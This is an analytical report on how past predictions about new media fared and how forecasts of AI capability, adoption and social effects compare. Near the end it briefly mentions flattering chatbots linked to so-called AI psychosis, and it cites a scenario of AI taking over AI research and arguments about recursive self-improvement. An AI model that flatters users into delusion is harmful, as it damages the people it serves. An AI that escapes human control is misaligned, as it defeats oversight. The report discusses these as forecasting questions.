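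In the first of the cycle's four stages, children take up a new medium and adults connect it with something that already worries them. In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared many of the children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben thinks such alarm spreads easily because people assume that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it.

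In the second stage, politicians take up the cause. It wins them attention and is less awkward than discussing poverty or inequality. They then ask scientists to find a solution, which brings the scientists funding and prestige.

In the third stage, which Orben most wants psychologists to notice, they start again with each invention because they have no shared theory of how media affect people. They first ask whether the medium harms children in general. Then they find that it depends on the child and the content, and later that troubled children may also seek out the medium. Researchers had reached some of these conclusions about films by 1933 and about radio by 1941, but the next group returned to the first question.

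In the fourth stage, the evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and people turn their attention to a newer medium. Even good evidence may not calm people. Thirty-one years after Himmelweit's reassuring study of English children, an editorial in *Pediatrics* still warned doctors not to play down television's effects merely because the research lacked "straightforward, statistically validated" proof.

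Orben's account describes the research on children and media very well, but it does not show that the fears were wrong, although the word "panic" suggests they were. Of the 65 claims, 18 were mainly fears or complaints. Seven of these were overestimates, six were about right, and one, about heresy, was too mild. The fears that came true include the flood of radio advertising and the loss of privacy on computer networks. This record is mixed, but much better than that of the moral promises, all nine of which failed.

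The remaining four fears are the only claims in the collection without a grade. They are that love poetry would spread vice, that telegraphic news was too fast for the truth, that television would be a powerful tool of propaganda, and that violent programmes would cause violent crime. This supports Orben in one respect. Claims about how a medium affects people's minds and morals are the hardest to check, so arguments about them can continue until people lose interest. But losing interest in a fear does not refute it. Parents no longer worry about radio addiction, perhaps because it never did much harm, and perhaps because children stopped listening to the radio.

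Researchers have also made progress by building on methods used for earlier media. Economists studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges by much the same method as television's arrival in American cities. But they still publish their findings long after a technology arrives. The careful studies of American television's effect on test scores and turnout appeared more than fifty years after television sets did, and the college study came out about sixteen years after Facebook opened to the general public.

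### When a prediction changes the outcome

Some predictions can help bring about what they predict. Williamson and colleagues explain this by comparing a forecast about a comet, which has no effect on the comet, with a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which can make it fail. Their best example from communications is a short 1987 film in which the computer company Hewlett-Packard imagined people in 1995 watching video on wireless tablets. The date was far too early, but David Skellern, an Australian engineer, has said that the film did much to inspire him to work on fast wireless data. He later co-founded Radiata, which made the first working chips for one of the early versions of Wi-Fi.

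Geels and Smit argue that sweeping promises about a technology regularly attract money and effort, and that more sober assessments follow once people have to make it work. On this view, some exaggeration is a normal stage in developing a technology, and promoters would be slow to stop exaggerating even if they knew how often earlier promises had failed.

A fear can also fail to come true because people act on it. Filippo de Strata's warning about cheap Bibles came true in much of northern Europe, but not in Venice. One possible reason is that Italian authorities shared his fear. From the 1540s the Venetian Inquisition tried people for heresy, and in 1559 Rome issued an index of banned books. If these measures worked, Filippo's prediction failed in Venice partly because it was reasonable enough for others to act on. Italy differed from Germany in many other ways that might explain the result,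 but the case shows why the scores may be slightly unfair to people who gave useful warnings.

Acting on a fear does not prove that the fear was justified or that the action helped. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment. Orben reports that Wertham's work was instrumental in getting laws passed to restrict them. Adolescent aggression remained a serious problem, and people later blamed other media for it.

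In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty for governments that would rather wait for evidence. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee its harmful effects. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When Hoover objected to radio advertising in February 1922, for example, no American station's business depended on it, and a ban would have disrupted very little. By 1935 advertisers were paying for many of the programmes that listeners liked best.

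## How have predictions about AI's social effects fared so far?

Governments now face Collingridge's difficulty with AI. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI widely known, opened to the public in November 2022. In 1995, when the web was equally young, nobody could have measured its effect on politics.

Predictions about AI are at least easier to score, because since 2016 researchers have regularly asked people for dates, figures and probabilities. Some have gone back to check the answers. Forecasts of capability, adoption and social effects need to be scored separately. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it. Adoption is how much people use it and pay for it, which is a direct effect. Social effects are the changes in jobs, elections and relationships, and most of these are derivative effects.

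### Capability

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, but neither group changed the other's views much.

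By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI won one in July 2025. On that question and three about scores on written tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

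These four mistakes should not be counted separately, because the same improvement in language models caused all of them. The Olympiad question could also be settled this soon only if AI won early, so it was bound to make forecasters look slow. Distrust of new technology alone does not explain the mistakes, since the forecasters also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

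AI researchers' forecasts were accurate at first. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. By December 2024 researchers were greatly underestimating progress, at least in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey of more than 1,000 of them whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040.

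The most accurate forecasts came from the 421 people who answered an online survey about 2025, most of them fairly new to AI work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found their median forecasts close on most tests, though they were predicting only one year ahead. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and those who expected this soonest were no more accurate about 2025 than the rest.

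| Forecast | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench): 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath): 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified): 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Overestimate |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld): 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% | Underestimate |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench): 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Underestimate |
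| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench Pro): 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, 2025) | 53% by end of 2025 | Underestimate |
| Software tasks of 3.4 hours, at 80% success, by end of 2026 (expert panel, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Underestimate |

The last row uses the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and a new model had doubled it before the survey closed. On the easier standard of 50% success, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a harder set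 of tasks and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Critics doubt that these hours mean much outside a test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons projected from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the projections were 33 and 41 times too long. Errors in timing the human testers are too small to explain this gap. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a large systematic error of that kind would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 and hardly affect the doubling time. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and their results often can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains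 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models have nevertheless improved quickly at paid work too. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable thirteen months later, so the model still fails more than half of the projects. Scores also rose on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions on which the best score was 8% in early 2025. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, and the best models were at roughly that level by then. Fable later scored 74.2% with tools.

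Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows how uneven AI's progress has been compared with the blog's ten January predictions for the year. By August AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, but it was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party, and none had organised a wedding.

One well-known forecast erred in the other direction, by predicting faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpassing people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and an August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised this to 70–90%. Both are the AI Futures Project's assessments of its own forecast, but an outside count from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), is not much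 harsher. It lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and nine as not yet testable.

The scenario may even have underestimated the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, several months ahead of the scenario. The range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

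In Todd's ranking of forecasts over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. Superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more than the other groups. In spring 2026, their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

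### Adoption

Forecasters nearly always expected people to take up television and computer networks sooner than they did, but most numerical forecasts of AI uptake have been too low. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd says they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

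AI use at work has grown less dramatically. Most of the expert panel's forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that they also expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, but it is too early to grade that forecast.

AI may have avoided the usual delay because people could use it on computers and phones they already had, whereas a household in 1950 had to buy a television set and needed a station within range. Revenue is an imperfect measure of what customers gain, since companies sometimes pay for software that their staff rarely open.

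Promises about particular products did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions came true. The failures included a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its score has the same bias as the old lists of famous mistakes.

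### Jobs and productivity

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. AI did get good at reading scans, but radiologists also do other work, and hospitals and insurers were slow to let software operate unsupervised.

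In April 2024, K. Krithivasan, the head of Tata Consultancy Services, told the Financial Times that AI might leave very little need for call centres, perhaps within a year or so. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a far smaller fall than Krithivasan suggested. The fall began in rich countries as chatbots spread, but companies had also been moving customers to apps and websites for years, and nobody has separated the two causes.

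It is too early to judge the largest forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that ends in 2030. Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of experts. Forecasters on the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected junior hiring at top technology firms to stay low.

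Most forecasters expected no large change in employment or GDP by now, and Todd says there has been none. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years, but above the roughly 1.5% that was normal between 2005 and the pandemic.

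It is too early to tell from American productivity growth which economists' forecasts are right. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to this growth for ten years, once businesses had widely adopted it. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT predicted a gain of at most 0.66% in total over ten years, on a slightly different measure. Goldman's forecast implies that growth will eventually be around 3% a year. It hasn't reached that rate, but the ten years have hardly started. The effect Acemoglu predicted is so small that ordinary year-to-year changes would hide it.

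### Elections and companionship

In an AP-NORC poll a year before the 2024 presidential election, 58% of American adults said AI would increase the spread of false information during the campaign. It almost certainly did, a little. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta had reasons to play the problem down, and fact-checkers miss things, but people who worry far more about AI have reached a similar view. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the writers of *AI 2027* as saying that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

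Those fears were mostly about fakes sent to voters, but voters have since begun to ask AI for information themselves. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. It will be difficult to find out whether the answers changed any votes. Television reached American cities years apart, which gave economists their natural experiments, whereas almost anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT on the day it opened. Italy, which blocked it for about a month in 2023, is one of the few exceptions.

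People who follow AI closely also expected the public to worry about it sooner. Epoch AI's forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. The biggest error in *AI 2027* was also in predicting public attention, although its writers now wonder whether they chose a poor measure.

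Aigazine reports that the expert panel expects 15% of adults to use AI companions by 2030 and 30% by 2040. In the spring 2026 survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public, but only 51% of superforecasters, thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. There is very little evidence on this yet. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more. Kraut's study of the early internet found a similar link that mostly disappeared a few years later.

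| Claim | Verdict in late 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform radiologists by 2021 (Hinton, 2016) | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| 58% of adults: AI will spread more falsehoods in the 2024 campaign (AP-NORC, 2023) | Partly borne out | Overestimate |
| Very little need for call centres within a year or so (Krithivasan, 2024) | Not borne out | Overestimate |
| 2% of Americans will call technology the top problem by end of 2025 (online survey, 2024–25) | Not borne out | Overestimate |
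| No large effect on GDP or employment by 2026 (most forecasters, 2025) | Borne out | About right |
| Almost 1.5 points a year of extra productivity growth (Goldman Sachs, 2023) | Too early | – |
| At most 0.66% in ten years (Acemoglu, 2024) | Too early | – |
| Half of entry-level office jobs gone by 2030 (Amodei, 2025) | Too early | – |
| 15% of adults will use AI companions by 2030 (expert panel, 2025) | Too early | – |

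Some of the panel's forecasts for 2030 will be hard to grade even in that year. In one case, the experts were asked what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 had been rapid. News reports described their answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The organisers corrected their own wording after a reader pointed out the difference in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

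### Were the effects harder to foresee than the technology?

Wise found that people predicted machines better than their effects, and some of the evidence on AI agrees. The 421 forecasters who predicted AI's test scores well were off by a factor of two on revenue and three on public concern. The tests gave them a clear trend to extend, but they had few good figures on anything else. State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review, grades its own predictions at 63% for research but 38% for geopolitics and for investment, though it made only four predictions in each of the last two areas. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AI as capable as people by 2027. The essay's one clear error so far was a prediction about the industry, that freely available models would decline.

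In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 settled questions from a set written in 2019 and found that forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated economic indicators. This pattern still roughly holds, except for the AI companies' own revenue.

On the largest question, Wise's gap seems reversed, since most forecasters were wrong about what AI would be able to do by 2026 but right that the economy would look much the same. They deserve only modest credit, because little change is usually a safe prediction. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant.

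Some forecasts may also have been right because two mistakes cancelled out. Someone who expected weak AI and a stable labour market was right about the labour market, but perhaps only because they were wrong about AI. If they had known in 2022 that AI would be solving famous mathematical problems four years later, they might have predicted mass unemployment by now. Forecasters have rarely published predictions conditional on how capable AI became, so nobody knows how many of them understood how slowly employers would respond.

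## How should this record change forecasts of how transformative AI will be?

Past predictions about new media should not greatly change anyone's estimate of how transformative AI will be, meaning how much it will change the economy and institutions compared with earlier technologies. Both sides can cite this record: sceptics correctly point out that people promised that the telegraph would bring world peace, and enthusiasts correctly reply that clever people dismissed the internet. The history is more useful for deciding which parts of a forecast to trust and how to word the rest.

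### How much can five cases show?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a few cases. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This assumes a uniform prior, which treats every underlying rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any cases are seen.

If contemporaries had underestimated four of the five media, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 5/7, or 71%, chance that people will underestimate the next one. But the 90% interval for the share of new media that people underestimate would run from 42% to 94%.

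The number of media that contemporaries underestimated is either zero or five, depending on the standard, not four. Among the graded claims, overestimates outnumber underestimates for every medium, from 4 versus 2 for printing to 11 versus 4 for the internet, so by that standard contemporaries underestimated none of them. But each medium also had at least one large effect that no known contemporary predicted, and if one such effect is enough to call a medium underestimated, all five were.

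| What counts as underestimating a medium | Cases | Chance for the next medium | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration only | 4 of 5 | 71% | 42–94% |
| More underestimates than overestimates among graded claims | 0 of 5 | 14% | 1–39% |
| At least one large missed effect | 5 of 5 | 86% | 61–99% |
| The same, if five related cases are worth two independent ones | 2 of 2 | 75% | 37–98% |

The same history therefore gives 14% or 86%, depending on a definition that people seldom state.

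Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent, and these five are not. Sarnoff promoted both radio and television, Gilfillan wrote about both, and admirers of each new medium repeated the promise that it would bring peace. The last row therefore counts the five as two independent cases, but two is only a guess, because nobody knows the right number.

The uniform prior is also a choice. Someone might instead have started out fairly sure that errors fall evenly in both directions, as if they had already seen ten overestimated media and ten underestimated ones. Five overestimated media in a row would then raise their probability that the next one is overestimated only from 50% to 60%.

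Individual claims provide more data than whole media. Laplace's rule adds one to the count for each of the three possible grades. By this rule, the next derivative claim has a 65% chance of being an overestimate, a 16% chance of being about right and a 19% chance of being an underestimate. For a direct claim, the chances are 30%, 43% and 27%. Claims aren't independent either, but the contrast between derivative and direct claims doesn't depend on the repeated promises of peace. Even without all nine promises of moral improvement, 14 of the remaining 25 derivative claims were overestimates.

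### "People said the same of the telegraph"

The value of bold claims about AI as evidence depends on how much more often people make such claims about technologies that turn out to be transformative than about ordinary ones. People who point out that such claims are made about everything usually mean that the claims about AI are worthless, but that would follow only if people made them equally often about both kinds of technology.

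Suppose people make bold claims about 90% of transformative technologies and 60% of ordinary ones. Suppose also that, before hearing any claims, someone gives a new technology a 20% chance of being transformative. Of 100 such technologies, 20 will be transformative and 80 ordinary. People will make bold claims about 18 of the transformative ones and 48 of the ordinary ones, so 18 of the 66 technologies with bold claims, or 27%, will be transformative. Hearing bold claims should therefore raise the estimate from 20% to 27%.

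An absence of bold claims would be more informative. Only 2 transformative technologies and 32 ordinary ones would arrive without them, so the estimate would fall to 6%. This doesn't help with AI, because people have made bold claims about it.

The figures of 90% and 60% are invented. The 90% is plausible, since all five media had admirers who expected them to change the world. The 60%, which is the share of ordinary technologies that attracted bold claims, matters more, and nobody knows its true value. If it were only 30%, hearing such claims would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%. If it were 90%, the estimate would stay at 20%.

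Past forecasting mistakes are weak evidence for or against bold claims about AI. Briggs and Maverick were wrong that the telegraph would end hostility between nations, but it did change markets, newspapers and diplomacy. Enthusiasts can cite Krugman's failed prediction that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, but people who doubted videotex were right. People's claims about a technology matter most when there is no better evidence, and anyone can now test what AI systems do.

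### The missing comparison group

To find the second rate, a researcher would need to study media that people promoted heavily and that then faded, because the five media in this report all succeeded.

Videotex outside France is an obvious candidate, and so is the Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. AT&T hoped for about a million sets by 1980, but only a few hundred ever went into commercial use.

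Millions of Americans bought Citizens Band (CB) radios in the mid-1970s, but the craze was over by the early 1980s. The radios let drivers talk to one another over short distances, and truckers used them to find fuel and warn each other about speed traps. Two other technologies may also count as failures: the newspapers sent by facsimile that Ogburn and Gilfillan listed in 1933, and the 3D television sets that manufacturers launched around 2010 and dropped within about seven years.

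The Picturephone shows how hard it will be to sort these cases. It failed completely as a product, but video calls are now ordinary. Researchers could count it as a failed product or as an idea that arrived decades too early, depending on which of the two they classify.

Picking failures by hand would also bring back survivorship bias in another form. People remember a flop best when the promises were ridiculous, so a list of famous flops would make bold claims about ordinary technologies look more common than they were. A better method would be to choose the media by a rule that ignores whether they succeeded, such as including every new communication device that one magazine covered in 1925, 1950 and 1975. The researcher should then spend the same number of hours searching for predictions about each, because successful media leave more records.

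Almost every device has at least one enthusiast, so a single enthusiast would be too low a bar for "bold claims". Nearly every device would meet it, whether or not it went on to change society, so the claims would carry no information. A better measure would be the share of articles about a device that predicted a change in politics, war or family life. Nobody seems to have compared devices this way.

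### Does AI belong with the other media?

Even a perfect comparison group would help only if AI resembles the technologies in it. Forecasters base their starting estimates on a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one, and people disagree about which class AI belongs to.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to take decades to transform the economy. Researchers first invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then decide whether to use them. Each stage limits how fast the economy can change, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits at the later stages.

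Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

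Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and customers have since paid AI companies far more than most forecasters expected. American productivity growth still looks ordinary, which fits slow diffusion. But ordinary growth in 2026 also fits a forecast that the big changes will begin in 2027 or 2028, so the productivity figures can't settle the dispute.

The best argument on the other side is that AI does cognitive work, whereas a medium carries thoughts that people have already had. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI, while no earlier medium could help design its successor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) predicted that each leading laboratory's "effective" workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, as AI took over research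 and engineering. AI systems might also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as rewriting a company's old software.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that better technical design can't overcome limits that lie outside the AI system. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a different blog, also distinguishes faster progress in models from wider effects on society, and suggests that better models may remove fewer of the barriers than people often assume. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", listed in *At a glance*, rests on two case studies. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves itself.

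Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself would be a major development in the history of technology. According to *When intelligence learns to invent itself*, the company also says that such a system has not arrived and is not inevitable, although its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of scientific progress, but the increase suggests that AI has changed how the company works.

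A feedback loop need not cause an explosion. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, with fast but fairly steady improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explores the mathematics and finds that much depends on how long each trip around the loop takes. Suppose every generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If each takes six months to build, capability grows exponentially, quadrupling every year. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on) never add up to more than a year, so capability would grow without limit within that year. Such extreme growth requires the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero, which is hard if each new model needs weeks of training and testing. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching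 that extreme.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who start from the principle that extraordinary changes rarely happen. But he thinks that none of their best arguments is conclusive, and that at most they show the enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

Researchers disagree about how likely the fast version is. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would speed itself up so much over the next three years that progress leapt ahead. He thinks the available evidence can't justify a higher number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%, because he thinks AI will probably automate AI research completely in 2027 and that its remaining weaknesses, such as its need for huge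 amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

These answers can serve as rough weights for the two reference classes. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of transforming the economy within ten years if it behaves like earlier technologies, and an 80% chance if it accelerates its own development. Someone who gives the second case a weight of 15%, near the middle of Erdil's range, gets 16% overall. Someone who gives it 50%, just below Kokotajlo's figure, gets about 43%. If a better study of old media halved the 5%, the totals would fall to 14% and 41%. The history of media can improve only the 5% estimate, and most of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the second case.

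The right reference class may also differ between effects. The journalist Derek Thompson framed the debate as whether AI is normal (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, but thinks AI is abnormal in its dangers, because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that they had never based their case about misuse on slow adoption. An attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. They rely on society building better defences, and they doubt that restricting AI models would work for long, since rivals can match the best ones within months.

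Slow institutions are a good reason to expect AI to change offices and hospitals gradually, but they offer little protection against computer crime. A forecaster could sensibly start from the record of earlier technologies when predicting change in offices and hospitals, and look for different cases when predicting computer crime.

### Writing better forecasts

People who disagree about the reference class can still agree on rules for writing forecasts. The evidence supports some of the rules below much better than others.

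| Rule | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Forecast capability, adoption and social effects separately | Strong support |
| Use wider intervals for derivative effects | Good support for widening them, none for any particular amount |
| Give a date and a measure | Strong support for making forecasts checkable, weak for making them accurate |
| Discount promises of moral improvement | Strong support for the five media, untested for AI |
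| Reserve some probability for missed effects | Strong support for reserving some, weak for how much |

Kokotajlo's own record supports the first rule. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. The guide calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but says that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One remedy is to forecast in two steps. A forecaster could first estimate the chance that AI will be able to handle most call-centre enquiries by 2029, then estimate how far employment would fall by 2032 if it can and if it can't. Readers could then tell whether an error lay in the forecast of the technology or of employers' response to it.

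Suppose someone expects AI to add 4 percentage points to unemployment by 2032, with a 90% interval of 2 to 6. Unemployment is a derivative effect, so an interval from –1 to 9 would be safer. Since most errors about such effects were overestimates, there is also a case for lowering the central figure to perhaps 3. Lowering it is riskier than widening the interval, because it assumes that AI forecasters make the same mistakes as radio forecasters. Nobody can work out the right width from the old predictions, because hardly any of them included an interval.

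Without dates and measures, nobody will know in 2032 who was right. The Foundation for American Innovation gave a date, but people could argue for years about what an "effective" workforce is. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor do not give probabilities, but they repeat in their guide a prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction would be easier to score if they said how large a lead would count as meaningful.

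Muehlhauser suggests naming a human judge for forecasts that are hard to word precisely, although this can be expensive. He also recommends scoring rules that reward people for stating what they really believe. The simplest squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they say 100%. A promoter in 1920 or a company leader today might still prefer to exaggerate, but they could expect a worse score for doing so.

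Promises that AI will make people wiser or more peaceful deserve strong skepticism, given how such promises about the five media turned out. Fears deserve less skepticism because they proved accurate much more often. None of the 65 claims is comparable to the warning that AI could cause human extinction, so old panics about crime dramas and comic books are not evidence for or against it. The probability of extinction depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. The absence of such a catastrophe in the past is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record one.

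The guide says that most observers did not expect AI companions to become so popular, or foresee what people call AI psychosis (delusions that seem to grow during long conversations with a flattering chatbot). Narayanan and Kapoor had expected chatbots to cause mental health problems of some kind, but they point out that predicting which problems is much harder. They conclude that governments should prepare to respond to surprises instead of relying on predictions.

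Forecasters can prepare in a small way for unforeseen effects by adding "something nobody has suggested yet" to every list of possible effects. For example, they might give it a 30% chance of being AI's largest effect on politics by 2040. We can't tell from the five media whether 30% is the right figure, but a forecaster in 1950 who gave this option zero would have excluded the possibility that television would lower midterm turnout.
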